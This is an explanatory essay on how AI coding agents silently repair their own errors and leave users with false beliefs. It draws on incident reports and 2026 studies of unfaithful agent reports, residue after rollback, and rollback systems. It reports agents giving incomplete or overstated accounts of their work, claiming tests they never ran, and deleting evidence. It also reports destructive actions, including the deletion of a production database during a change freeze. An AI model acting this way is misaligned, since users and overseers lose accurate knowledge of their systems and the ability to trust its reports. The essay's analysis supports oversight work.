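# How an AI agent's unreported repair of its own error leaves the user with false beliefs

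## What a silent repair is and which of the user's beliefs it makes false

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, running commands or calling online services. Agents make mistakes and correct some of them before the task ends. A *silent repair* happens when an agent causes an error, notices it and acts to undo it without telling the user. The user then continues working with beliefs about the files or database that are no longer true. The problem concerns both software engineering, where coding agents now work for long stretches without supervision, and human factors, the study of how people work with machines. Human factors researchers have studied a closely related problem in aircraft cockpits since the 1980s.

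*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 695 documented incidents, defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment, reasons with some autonomy and acts towards goals that a user has set. It treats autonomy as a matter of degree, measured by how much the system does between one point of human involvement and the next. The more an agent does between those points, the more chances it has to make an error and repair it without the user seeing either.

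In an invented case, a developer who runs a web shop asks an agent to add a new mail server to the shop's configuration file, which holds the program's settings. The agent should insert one line, but it replaces the whole file with one that contains only the mail settings, and the other sixty lines are lost. The file contains passwords, so the developer keeps it out of version control (the system that stores past versions of code), and no earlier copy exists. The agent's next command fails because the program can no longer find its database. The agent then rewrites the file from what it still has of the text it read at the start of the session, and fills the gaps with common default values. One of these defaults makes the shop wait 30 seconds for an answer from its payment provider. The developer had raised that limit from 30 to 120 seconds after a run of failed payments. All the tests pass,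 since none of them involves a slow payment. In its closing message, the agent reports that the mail server is in place and the tests pass.

Users of real agents describe much the same thing. In a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, a user reports that several agents working in parallel overwrote one another's edits. Recovery attempts then wiped out earlier work that nobody had saved to version control. The agent wrote the lost work again without asking and left the project partly reconstructed.

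Such a session leaves two records. The *execution log* automatically records the agent's actions and the results it received. The *report* is the text that the agent writes to the user about its work, usually at the end. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) stress in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that the software around the language model records each call as the agent makes it, while the report comes from the same process whose behaviour it describes. In the web shop, the log contains the overwriting, the failed command and the sixty rewritten lines. Logs can be detailed enough to recover lost work. When the programmer Willison (2026) lost a prototype in a computer crash, he found the code in the session logs that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had kept on his disk.

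Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, observe that developers rarely follow each action an agent takes, so the agent's report often becomes their main account of what has changed. *Coding Agents for Coding Theory* (2026) describes an example from mathematical research. The summary of a computer search for large codes gave 112 as the best size across every class of symmetry, although the search had skipped some classes. The solver had also left some cases unfinished and marked its answers there as unproven, but the summary, which the human collaborator was reading, omitted that mark. Three weeks later the researchers had a code of size 116, and at least one code of that size lay in a class that the search could not express.

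### The four conditions

In a silent repair, an agent causes an error, notices it, acts to undo it and does not tell the user. If any of these conditions is missing, it is a different problem and usually needs a different remedy.

A user can also end up with false beliefs when the agent did not cause the error. In *Cursor IDE silently runs git stash + git reset HEAD*, another user reports that the editor itself moved two and a half hours of uncommitted work out of his working folder during an agent's session and into a git stash, where he found it only later. He was as wrong about the state of his files as the web shop developer. But the agent had no error of its own to report, so a rule requiring agents to report honestly would not have helped him, and he asks for a notice from the editor instead.

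An agent must notice its error to repair it silently, and agents often don't. An agent has noticed an error when its own text names the error or its next actions address it, a test that requires no theory of machine awareness. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build software in stages, examined the stages that came after a failed one. In 94.9% of them, the agent never noticed the earlier error. In the 50 stages where it did, it repaired the error 34 times. Most of these inherited errors therefore stayed in the code, unknown to both the agent and the user.

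Slips within a single run are probably easier to catch, because many produce an error message at once, as the overwritten configuration file did. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of agents that work through the command line, found that successful runs contain errors too. They differed from failed runs in how they recovered, responding to error signals far more consistently, at a rate of 92%. Self-repair is therefore an ordinary part of how agents succeed, which is one reason it matters what they tell the user about it.

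If the agent doesn't try to undo its error, the damage remains visible, or at least discoverable. Another Cursor user, in *AI replaces entire file instead of editing it*, describes an agent that replaced a whole Makefile, a file of named shortcuts for routine commands, with one that served only the current task. The shortcuts for deploying the software and running it locally disappeared in a commit of about 62 files, where a reviewer could easily miss the loss. But the next person to type the deployment shortcut would get an error message. If the agent had rewritten the shortcuts from memory, the command would have run, perhaps with a slightly different effect, and nobody would have had a reason to check the Makefile.

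If the agent does tell the user about its error, the damage may be just as bad, but the user's beliefs about their work stay up to date, and they know where to look for the damage. In an exchange that a user of Google's coding agent posted as *Antigravity is ....., pretends it panics*, the agent admits wiping uncommitted work, names the three files it affected and offers to rewrite the lost code. Wang and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company founder's production database during a freeze on all changes and then itself reported the deletion.

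Telling the user here means naming the error in text addressed to them. A log entry does not count. A line such as "tidied up the configuration" does not count either, because the user could not learn from it that the file had been lost.

### What the user goes on believing

A user's *mental model* of a system is what they believe about its current state, how it got there and how it will respond. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, a 1998 report to NASA on airline cockpits, Woods and Sarter use the term for pilots' understanding of how their automated systems work in different situations. They trace automation surprises, in which a crew finds the aircraft doing something unexpected, to a gap between what the crew thinks the automation is doing and what it is actually doing.

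A *stale belief* is a part of the mental model that was reasonable when the user formed it but has since become false because of a change the user doesn't know about. The web shop developer's belief that the shop waits 120 seconds is stale. She is unlikely to check it because she typed the number herself.

After reading the agent's closing message, she holds three kinds of beliefs. Some are about the current state of the system. She believes that the waiting time is 120 seconds and that the note she wrote to explain it is still in the file. Others are about what happened. She believes that the only change made to the file since her last edit was the addition of one line. She also has beliefs about how the agent behaves, for instance that it inserts a line when she asks for one and that she can safely let it edit her configuration files.

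A silent repair can leave the user with a false belief about a file's history even when her beliefs about its present contents are true. Suppose the agent had restored all sixty lines exactly. She would be right about what the file contains, but she would still wrongly believe that nobody had touched the database settings. If the running shop read the file in the minute before the agent restored it, the shop lost access to its database for that minute, and a few customers saw an error page. When she later looks for the cause, she will rule out the configuration file because she doesn't know it was changed. The agent's silence is enough to make her belief about the history false, but her beliefs about the present state are false only if the repair left some residue, meaning whatever still differs from the state that would exist had the error not happened.

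The user's estimate of how careful the agent is was too high even before the slip, so the silent repair did not make it false. But by not reporting the repair, the agent withheld evidence that would have lowered the estimate. Most of the human errors that follow from a silent repair come from false beliefs about state and history instead. The user relies on a setting, a record or an account that is not as she remembers it, or explains a fault by events that did not happen.

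### Two failures that resemble it

An agent can also leave its failure unrepaired and report success. Yang and colleagues describe a user who complained of missing database tables. The agent added calls that were supposed to create the tables and said they would now exist in time. The user restarted the server and met the same errors. The agent found the cause only after the user challenged it: its routine was discarding every instruction to the database because each block of instructions began with a comment. *Failure as a Process* similarly finds that runs that can no longer recover often end in manufactured success. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists a case in which Claude claimed to have tested its work end to end when it had not.

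In all of these, the report contains a false or unsupported claim, and a user can discover this by checking the claim. The web shop developer has no such claim to check, because the mail server is in place and the tests do pass. Yang and colleagues label a report unfaithful if it contradicts the records or asserts more than they establish, and by that standard her agent's message would very likely count as faithful. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 reports, but that figure does not measure silent repairs.

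Counts of users' complaints do not measure silent repairs either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, counts a problem only when the developer visibly corrects the agent or pushes back, which a developer cannot do about a repair they never discover.

The other case that resembles a silent repair is an agent working from outdated information. Wang and colleagues note that a highly autonomous agent can keep acting on an incorrect internal state and carry the error into later steps. This happened in the Cursor user's session after the editor had moved his work away. The agent continued from the last committed version without detecting the loss, and by then the editor's automatic summary of the conversation had also removed the earlier changes from the agent's memory. An agent in this position can correct its information by reading the files again.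 After a silent repair, the agent already has the correct information, at least for a while, but the user does not.

One condition can follow the other, though. Once a summary replaces the early part of the web shop session, the agent too may lose the information that the figure of 30 was a guess, leaving it only in the log.

### Silence without deceit

A silent repair doesn't have to be intended to deceive. Agents do sometimes deceive. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, many of them with elements of deception. But an agent can also leave out a repair innocently, because the problem no longer exists when it writes its report. The user asked for a mail server and has one, and a summary that listed every corrected slip would make that result hard to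 find. Closing reports also leave out most of what agents do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that, across 5,851 real sessions, the reports referred to about one action in eleven.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that omission need not be concealment. The researchers stopped coding agents at fixed points in 37 tasks and asked them about the state of the work, including failures and risks. The agents answered 93.6% of the questions correctly, while a language model that had only their accumulated reports answered 52.0% correctly. So when asked, the agents disclosed much that they had not reported. This evidence is indirect, because the questions covered the work in general rather than repaired mistakes, and a correct answer doesn't reveal why the report left something out. It doesn't prove that any single omission was innocent, but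 it fits an agent that omits what seems settled better than one that hides it. The agents' willingness to answer is little help to the user, though, because she can't ask about a failure she has never heard of.

The agent's motive makes no difference to what the user believes. In *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study of 8,600 coding sessions, the test for overselling is whether a user who reads only the agent's prose would form an inaccurate picture even though the agent had the accurate one available. The test doesn't require that the agent lied on purpose.

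### From the repair to the error

Some weeks later, the payment provider responds slowly one afternoon and the shop's payments start to fail. The developer remembers that she dealt with slow responses long ago by raising the waiting time to 120 seconds. She concludes that the provider must be rejecting the payments, and spends the evening moving the shop to another provider.

The agent's slip led to what happened that evening through four steps. The repair left the wrong number, 30, in the file. The report mentioned neither the slip nor the repair. She didn't notice the difference because the shop ran and the tests passed. Then she acted on the number she remembered. A change at any step could have prevented the harm. An exact restoration would have left the right number in the file, one sentence in the report would have sent her to check it, and she might have noticed the error if she had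 happened to look at the settings. Without a slow afternoon, she might not have acted on the number she remembered, and the wrong one could have stayed in the file for years without harming anyone.

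## What a repair leaves changed in files, databases, accounts and environments

The agent in the web shop stopped working on the configuration file once the shop ran again and the tests passed, so its guess of 30 seconds stayed in the file.

In most repairs, the agent detects its error through a symptom, such as a command that can no longer find the database. It then takes a corrective action and checks whether the symptom has gone. Repairs are often quick. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop programs and websites, agents recovered from just over half of their errors on the desktop tasks, in a median of two steps.

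The agent tends to check for the symptom it saw. If the program failed because it couldn't find its database, the agent restarts the program and sees whether it finds the database. "Repaired" therefore means that the system passes that check, and anything the check doesn't cover can still be different from what it was before the error. Of the sixty lines in the web shop's file, the tests might depend on twenty. The other forty could hold any values the program can read, and the tests would still pass.

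Comparing the result with a saved copy would be a stricter check, but the agent had no copy. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from a small company, gives three requirements for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must be able to write it back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the changed state. The web shop's agent did not meet the first requirement and never checked the third.

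### Residue

Residue is any difference between the state after the repair and the state that would exist if the error had never happened. The latter is not always the same as the state before the error, because other people and programs keep working in the meantime.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the difference with text files. They had an agent's tool change one paragraph and a second writer change another, then undid the agent's edit in several ways. In all four versions of the test, restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. A three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to separate the two edits, removed the agent's edit and kept the second writer's, so it left no residue. An agent that checked its repair against the saved copy would have rejected the merged file and accepted the restored one, even though the restored file was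 missing the second writer's work.

*A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) puts this comparison in mathematical form for databases. Let S be the state before the error. Let X be everything that happened next, including the error, the repair and the work that others did on top of the error. Let Y be that other work run alone. Starting from S, the two runs end in the states X(S) and Y(S). If the two states are equal, the paper calls the history sound, because the repair has removed both the direct and the indirect effects of the error. Residue is any difference between X(S) and Y(S).

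Their example is a flight with 100 seats, 95 of them reserved. A counter shows that the system has rejected 10 requests so far. An agent reserves the last five seats by mistake. A family then asks for three seats, and the system rejects the request. Afterward, the agent notices its mistake and cancels the five reservations.

| | Reserved seats | Rejected requests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | 95 | 10 |
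| After the mistake and the cancellation | 95 | 11 |
| If the mistake had never happened | 98 | 10 |

An agent that checks the number of reservations finds 95, the same as before, and sees no sign that three people are without seats. Korth and colleagues regard this outcome as unsound but acceptable for an airline, though it might not be acceptable to the family.

Undoing an error leaves no lasting effects if nobody read the wrong value before the repair. If somebody did, the repair can still leave none, provided that the repair and the other work give the same result in either order. For example, if an agent adds 2 to a stock count by mistake and subtracts 2 an hour later, the count will still be correct after any sales made in between. But if a program checked the count during that hour and decided there was no need to order more stock, subtracting 2 doesn't reverse that decision.

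### Undoing an effect in meaning

Databases group changes into *transactions* and can cancel a transaction completely until it commits, which makes the changes permanent. After that, other programs may have built on the result. Garcia-Molina and Salem addressed this problem for long-running work in *Sagas* (1987). They divided a long transaction into smaller ones, so that other work can run in between. If the whole can't finish, the system runs a *compensating transaction* for each part it has completed.

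A compensating transaction undoes an effect in meaning, without restoring the earlier state. Korth and colleagues give the example of a customer who returns goods to a shop for a refund or store credit. The sale may already have prompted an order to the supplier and put the customer on a mailing list, and whether the shop reverses those effects too depends on policy. Compensation guarantees only a consistent state, which may differ from the state that would exist without the sale, so some effects can remain even when compensation works as intended. Microsoft's guide for software developers, *Compensating Transaction Pattern*, advises avoiding the need for compensation where possible.

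Most of an agent's own corrections are compensations too. An agent that recognises an error can normally only add corrective actions to the ones it has already taken (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AgentRewind*). Waghmare and Sufi saw this in a tool for the database SQLite, which committed each change before returning a result, so a later rollback had no open transaction to cancel. An agent improvises the compensating step after the error and reverses only the effects it knows about, whereas the designer of a saga writes that step in advance and can work out what else depends on the original action.

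### Files

In Git, the most widely used version control system, an agent can easily undo damage to a file with `git restore`, which replaces the file in the working folder with the version Git has stored. If the developer had spent the afternoon editing that file without staging or committing the changes, the command erases that work along with the agent's damage, and Git has no copy to recover. Git then lists the file as unchanged, which an agent can easily mistake for proof of a complete repair. The Cursor user whose agents wiped unsaved work during recovery attempts described this kind of loss.

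Commands that undo a commit can leave subtler differences. Waghmare and Sufi reversed commits with a soft reset, which moves the project's history back one step and leaves the files alone. In ordinary cases this restored everything they measured. When the commit had completed a merge of two branches, the files matched their earlier state, but the markers recording that a merge was in progress were missing. Without those markers, Git doesn't record that the next commit joins two branches. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the reset removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's. These were small tests on invented files, two for each case, so they show that these differences can occur, but not how often.

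An agent that has no copy to restore may write the content again. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how well language models can restore a document after editing it. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 professional fields, asked for an edit, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category, and asked the same model to reverse it in a separate session. After the reversal, the three best models scored between 94 and 97 out of 100 for similarity to the original. After twenty such interactions, they had lost about a quarter of the content on average.

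The study tested models on reversing planned edits, which differs from repairing a slip, and newer models have since replaced the ones it tested. Most of the tested models also handled Python code without loss, so a rewritten program is probably safer than a rewritten ledger. But the errors were few and severe, so they are hard to find by skimming a restored file. Four of the models scored slightly worse when given basic tools for reading, writing and running code.

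A file also has properties that its text doesn't show. If an agent deletes a file and creates it again, the new file usually gets default permissions. A password file that only its owner could read may become readable to every account on the machine, and a script may no longer run because it lost its executable flag. Comparing the old and new text would show no difference. Git wouldn't show the change to the password file's permissions either, because it records whether a file is executable but not who can read it.

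### Databases

Restoring a database from a backup removes everything written to it since the backup was made. If an agent damages a table at 11:00 and restores the 9:00 backup, two hours of customers' orders disappear along with the damage. Smaller repairs carry the same risk. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, undoing the creation of a table also erased a row that someone had added to it later, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

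They also tried a more careful method, which reverses a change only if the row still holds the value the tool wrote. This protected later work, but if someone had changed the row again, the reversal affected no rows. A database doesn't normally treat that as an error, so an agent that looks only for error messages would conclude the repair had worked.

Many databases number new rows with a counter. PostgreSQL's counters, called sequences, don't reuse numbers from a transaction that is cancelled, because reusing them would force each transaction to wait for the one before it. Suppose the last invoice is number 1,000, and an agent inserts 500 test invoices and then cancels the transaction. The next real invoice will be number 1,501. The program works as before, but to an accountant who relies on unbroken numbering, 500 invoices will appear to be missing. Numbers can also collide. If an agent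 rebuilds a lost table and copies in the old rows with their old numbers, the new counter still starts at 1, and the next insertion can fail because a row with that number already exists.

One database change can set off others through a *trigger*, a small program inside the database that runs whenever a row changes. If an agent deletes a hundred orders by mistake and inserts them again, a trigger may stamp each one with today's date or add two entries to an audit table. A developer can also set up a database to delete dependent rows automatically. Deleting a customer then also deletes the customer's orders, and reinserting the customer doesn't restore them.

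Other systems may have copied the wrong data before the agent repaired it. Companies feed their databases into search indexes, caches and reporting systems, often on a schedule. If a nightly export runs between the error and the repair, the next morning's sales report will have the wrong figures even though the agent has corrected the database.

### Accounts

Some actions in accounts cannot be undone. If an agent emails the wrong customer, it can delete the stored message and send an apology, but the customer has still read the email. Waghmare and Sufi classify any intended delivery to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message afterwards.

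A repair can also cause an error when the original action had worked. Suppose an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer 1,200 dollars. The service makes the charge, but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The agent sees a failure and sends the request again. This time the confirmation arrives, so the agent's check succeeds, but the customer has paid twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) simulated such lost confirmations in payments, messaging, customer records and other business systems. Simply retrying the request left a duplicate effect in 53% of trials, including all 400 trials of the five workflows that had no guard against repetition.

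The 53% doesn't describe how often a current leading agent would make this mistake, because the main study used two small Llama models and the software around them was set to retry automatically. The outcome also depended heavily on the receiving service. Three services could recognise a repeated request by a unique key, and they produced no duplicates when requests included one. The second charge here comes from the agent's attempt to fix a network failure.

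An agent that recreates a deleted user account with the same name and email address may not restore its permissions, even though the list of users looks the same as before. Many systems attach permissions to an internal identifier that the administrator seldom sees. Windows, for example, gives the new account a new security identifier, and permissions set for the old one don't apply to it. The person may lose access to shared folders, or may regain default rights that an administrator had deliberately restricted.

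If an agent mistakenly revokes the access key that a program uses to reach an online service, it usually has to create a new one because the service won't reissue the old one. It puts the new key in the program's settings and confirms that the program connects. A backup script on another server may still use the old key, in which case it will fail the next time it runs.

### Environments

A program's environment is the software and settings around it, much of which lies outside the project's own files. An agent might upgrade a software library, find that the upgrade breaks the program, and go back to the old version. The upgrade may also have installed newer versions of other libraries, and reinstalling the first library doesn't necessarily reverse those changes, so the program may work again but with a combination of versions that nobody chose.

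Environment variables are named settings that a program usually receives when it starts. If an agent changes one by mistake, restarts a service and then corrects the variable, the service keeps the wrong value until its next restart. An agent might also stop a service that has a file open, repair the file and never start the service again. If that service makes the nightly backups, they stop while the rest of the system runs normally, and the user may not notice until somebody needs one.

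Restoring files can make them inconsistent with the programs that use them. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a faster way to save and restore agents' working environments, notes this problem in existing agent software that resets a project through Git. The files return to their earlier contents, but the running processes keep their current state.

Reopening a closed browser tab can fail to restore text the user had typed. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into web forms, closed the tab and restored it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in plain text boxes, but Safari did so only if the page itself had saved it. All three browsers lost unsaved drafts in rich text editors, the kind with formatting buttons. An agent that accidentally closes a user's tab and checks only that the page is open again would miss the lost draft.

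### What rollback systems can restore

Several systems now save an agent's environment at intervals so that the agent or the user can return to an earlier point. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined twelve of them in *Safe to Resume?* and sorted them by what they restore. Some restore only the agent's record of its work, others also restore the project's files, and others restore a whole *sandbox*, an isolated environment with its own files and running programs. In all three groups, returning to an earlier point does not undo the agent's effects on the outside world.

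| System | What it restores | What it leaves as it is |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | The agent's messages, results and pending steps | Files, running programs, outside services |
| Hermes | Project files and the latest turn of the conversation | Running programs, files elsewhere, outside services |
| Cline | Project files, the task history, or both | Running programs, files elsewhere, outside services |
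| AgentRewind | The project folder and the agent's context | Running programs, network requests, outside services |
| E2B | The files and memory of a sandbox | Outside services |
| Planarian | The files and memory of a sandbox, and supported database changes | Outside effects that bypass its database proxy |

Hermes, a general-purpose agent, saves a copy of each project folder at most once per turn of the conversation, just before the first change. By default, it skips files larger than 10 megabytes. If the agent does an hour of good work in one turn and then makes a mistake, the latest saved copy is from before that hour of work.

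Returning to a saved point can still work better than patching. Zhuang and colleagues compared AgentRewind with three other methods on 82 long engineering tasks. Agents that carried on after a failure stopped making progress earliest, while those that could rewind completed the most tasks. But AgentRewind can't undo a network request or a change in an outside service.

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest in this respect. It combines sandbox snapshots with compensating transactions for a remote database. A proxy program between the agent and the database saves the affected rows before each change and records which rows the change touched. To roll back, it undoes the changes in reverse order, restoring old values and deleting added rows. The prototype supports only SQL, the standard database language, and rejects any request it can't reverse.

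Saving a restore point after every action added about 1% to completion time on system administration tasks and 3% on 50 database tasks. The evaluation doesn't test how closely a restored database matches the original. Guo and colleagues claim only that it returns to a "logically equivalent point". For instance, deleting an added row doesn't turn back the counter that numbered it. The design also assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which would rarely be true of a busy shop's database.

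AgentRewind gives the agent a summary of the abandoned attempt, and Planarian adds a notice of the rollback to the agent's context. Guo and colleagues warn that without this notice, the agent might act on outdated information. A user who isn't told of the rollback runs the same risk. Planarian lets users inspect the list of saved points, but they have to think to check it.

### Whether a perfect repair needs a report

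Even if an agent restores everything exactly and verifies the result, the user is right only about the present state and still has a false belief about the history, as with the exactly restored configuration file.

The agent that made the mistake also has to judge whether its repair was perfect. If it wrongly assumed that the normal waiting time was 30 seconds when it rewrote the file, it will probably assume the same when it checks the file. It would also need to know what others did between the error and the repair. In the airline example, it would have to find out that the family's request was rejected, which the number of reserved seats doesn't show.

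The final state may also hide what happened. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, planted a file that secretly ran extra code and left a marker when it did. The code ran in 62 of 90 trials, and in 10 of those 62 the agent deleted or overwrote the marker. Someone inspecting only the final state could have concluded that the code had never run. An agent cleaning up after its own error can remove evidence in the same way, though these cases weren't silent repairs because the agents hadn't written the planted code.

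The objection holds for some small repairs. If an agent misspells a word in a file it created a minute ago and corrects it before anyone or anything has read the file, the user loses nothing by not hearing about it. But the objection doesn't cover repairs to a configuration file that a running shop may have read. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that an agent notify the user even after actions it could reverse completely.

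## How the repair drops out of the agent's report

Agents correct errors in most of the work they complete. *Failure as a Process* analysed 1,794 runs on 89 tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which an agent works by typing commands in an isolated environment. The runs combined seven language models with three *scaffolds*, the software that passes a model's commands to the computer and returns the results. A language model drafted notes on each run, and human annotators checked them and settled every label. In 71% of the 610 successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. The median recovery took five steps.

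The models date from 2025 and include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models may make fewer errors on tasks of this size, though users also give them longer tasks. The study counts any problematic step as an error, which can include a command that failed without changing anything, so not every recovery repaired damage. The agents also had no user to report to, because Terminal-Bench passes a run if the final state satisfies its tests. The 71% therefore indicates how often an agent has a corrected error to report, but not how often it reports one.

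### How much of the work reaches the report

Xu and colleagues tested how much a reader can learn from an agent's reports. Each of their 37 tasks was a real issue in an open-source Python project. The agent investigated the issue, wrote a fix, ran tests and reported the results, and assessed the remaining risks. After each of the four stages, a language model listed facts from the execution record, such as failed attempts, decisions and risks, and turned a sample of them into questions with reference answers. The same model then answered each question from the agent's accumulated reports and again from the full record, without seeing the reference answer. The researchers dropped the few questions that the model could answer from the task description alone or couldn't answer from the full record, which left 4,799. The model scored 92.7% with the full record, compared with the 52.0% mentioned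 earlier with the reports.

The gap remained even when the agent's work succeeded. In the 30 tasks where hidden tests confirmed the fix, the reports at the last stage supported a score of 57.1%, against 91.9% for the full record. The gap was this large even though the researchers had just asked the agent to assess the remaining risks, which an ordinary user might not do. In one task, on the web framework Django, the agent had worked out that some sites with custom user accounts could show a server error after a password change instead of logging the user out. It left the condition that triggers the error out of its reports.

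These scores are for a reader who has every report from the session. With only the most recent report, which may be closer to what a busy user reads, the model scored 23.9% across the whole study.

Reports were especially likely to convey too little about failures. Xu and colleagues sorted the facts that report readers missed into ten categories and had an automatic classifier judge whether the reports conveyed them. It judged that 89% of the missed facts about failures were not conveyed, the highest share in any category, compared with 55% for progress. A fact could count as not conveyed even if the report mentioned it. When two people checked a sample from all the categories, each found that the reports mentioned more than half of the missed facts, but without enough detail to answer the question. A line such as "tidied up the configuration" would be an example.

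One omission in the study comes close to a silent repair. In a task on the testing tool pytest, the agent wanted to compare its fix with the original code. It backed up two changed files, restored the originals and started the tests, but a strict shell setting stopped the command before any test ran, leaving the project without the fix. The agent copied its changes back from the backups and repeated the comparison without the setting. Its reports included the result of the comparison but left out the interruption and the restoration. The model with only the reports was asked about the failed attempt three times and never answered correctly, while the model with the full record always did.

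The user probably lost nothing here, since the agent had made the backups a moment earlier. But if one of the backups had been incomplete and the tests had still passed, the agent could have written the same report.

A single model, HY4-preview, did the coding, wrote and answered the questions, and did much of the grading, so the result might reflect that model's habits. But when the researchers repeated the measurement on the same runs with a different model, DeepSeek, the gap was 39.8 points, close to the original 40.7. The tasks were not a random sample and leaned towards easy ones, but adding 39 more tasks raised the gap to 43.8 points. Some questions concerned details that few supervisors need, such as the names of two test scripts, but the gap was still 36.1 points among questions that two models independently judged useful for supervision. The study did not include human readers.

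Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied ordinary use instead. Their figure of one action in eleven comes from 5,115 sessions that had both a log and a final report. The sessions are part of SWE-chat, a public collection recorded by developers working on their own projects. For each session, the researchers calculated *omission*, the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to. The mean was 0.906.

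Most of that figure reflects how much longer the sessions are than the reports. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so a four-claim report on a 59-action session can cover at most about 7% of the actions. If an agent runs the tests a dozen times and reports that it ran them, eleven of those runs count as omitted, even though most users wouldn't want to hear about them.

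Omission was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions. A user therefore can't take a sparse report as a sign that something went wrong, since reports on untroubled sessions are almost as sparse.

### Reports that drift towards the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the final report resembles that plan more than it resembles the work. They call this tendency *narrative repair*. "Repair" here means smoothing over a departure from the plan when describing the work, not fixing a file.

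To compare the three texts, they reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of six action types, including reading, writing and executing. They then found the longest common subsequence, or LCS, of each pair. This is the longest series of actions that occurs in both sequences in the same order, with gaps allowed. Writing |P| for the number of steps in the plan and |R| for the number in the report, the two measures are:

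Divergence = 1 − LCS(P, L) / |P|

Repair index = LCS(R, P) / |R| − LCS(R, L) / |R|

Divergence is 0 if the agent carried out every planned step in order and 1 if it carried out none. The repair index runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

Suppose an agent plans to read a configuration file, change it and run the tests. Instead, it reads the file, runs the tests, changes the file and stops. Two of the three planned steps occur in the planned order, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 1/3. The agent then reports that it changed the file and ran the tests. The plan contains both steps in that order, which gives 2/2. The log contains them in the opposite order, so only one can match, which gives 1/2. The repair index is 1 − 1/2, or 1/2. Both reported actions took place, but a reader would assume that the tests had checked the change, which happened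 only in the plan.

The same calculation for the web shop gives a different result.

| | Tests run too early | Web shop |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | read, write, execute | read, write, execute |
| Log | read, execute, write | read, write, execute, write, execute |
| Report | write, execute | write, execute |
| Divergence | 1/3 | 0 |
| Repair index | 1/2 | 0 |

The web shop's agent read the file, overwrote it, ran a command that failed, rewrote the file and ran the tests. The log contains all three planned steps in the right order, and the report fits the plan and the log equally well. A silent repair can therefore leave both measures at zero, because a second write and a second execution look like more of the same work.

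In the 2,327 sessions that had a plan, a log and a report, the median repair index was 0, and 38.7% of sessions had a positive one, so reports were not generally skewed towards the plan. But the index rose as sessions diverged from their plans. On the fitted line, it is 0.77 higher for a session that departed completely from its plan than for one that followed it.

Part of this rise may come from the formulas. When divergence is 0, the log contains the whole plan in order, so anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, and the index can't be positive whatever the agent writes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich showed that differences in length don't explain the relationship, but their check doesn't remove this constraint.

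They also state that their data can't show why reports drift. If agents do rely on their plans when they write reports, that would be one way for a corrected error to be left out, since the plan wouldn't include a mistake such as accidentally overwriting a file.

### What false claims cost

Yang and colleagues studied what reports get wrong. They randomly sampled 500 sessions from SWE-chat, the collection Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also used, and obtained 435 usable reports, each from a different session. One researcher compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and log, and another checked the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of those.

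The researchers also collected 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69.3% overstated success, and only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken or what an action had changed. This last group is the closest to a silent repair. The report from the web shop's agent would have belonged there if it had said that the agent changed only one line of the file.

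Yang and colleagues also found that after users challenged a report, dealing with the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes, and in the slowest tenth of cases the recorded time exceeded 32 minutes. These times exclude the time the agent spent waiting for the user's next message, so they understate how much of the user's time the problem took.

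A silent repair could do much more harm than it did in these cases, where the user had noticed the problem and could still ask the agent about it in the same conversation. The web shop developer's problem surfaced weeks later as a payment failure, and she had no reason to connect it with the agent.

### Why agents leave repairs out

Agents may leave out a repair because they build their reports around the result, where the corrected error no longer shows. *Coding Agents for Coding Theory* describes a similar case, in which the summary of a mathematical search left out the search's gaps. None of those gaps had raised an error message for the agent to deal with.

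Passing tests probably encourage such summaries, because an agent that treats a passing test as the end of the job sees it as the obvious thing to report. In *FeatureArc*, agents stopped when their own tests passed, but only 52.7% of the stages that ended this way passed the benchmark's hidden tests.

But reports describe actions as well as results. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that 62.7% of claims described an action and 32.0% an outcome. If the explanation is right, agents must be reporting the actions that contributed to the result and omitting those they later reversed. Xu and colleagues found that a high share of failures weren't conveyed, which fits this, but neither study tested it. A direct test would compare how often agents report errors they corrected with how often they report similar errors they couldn't correct.

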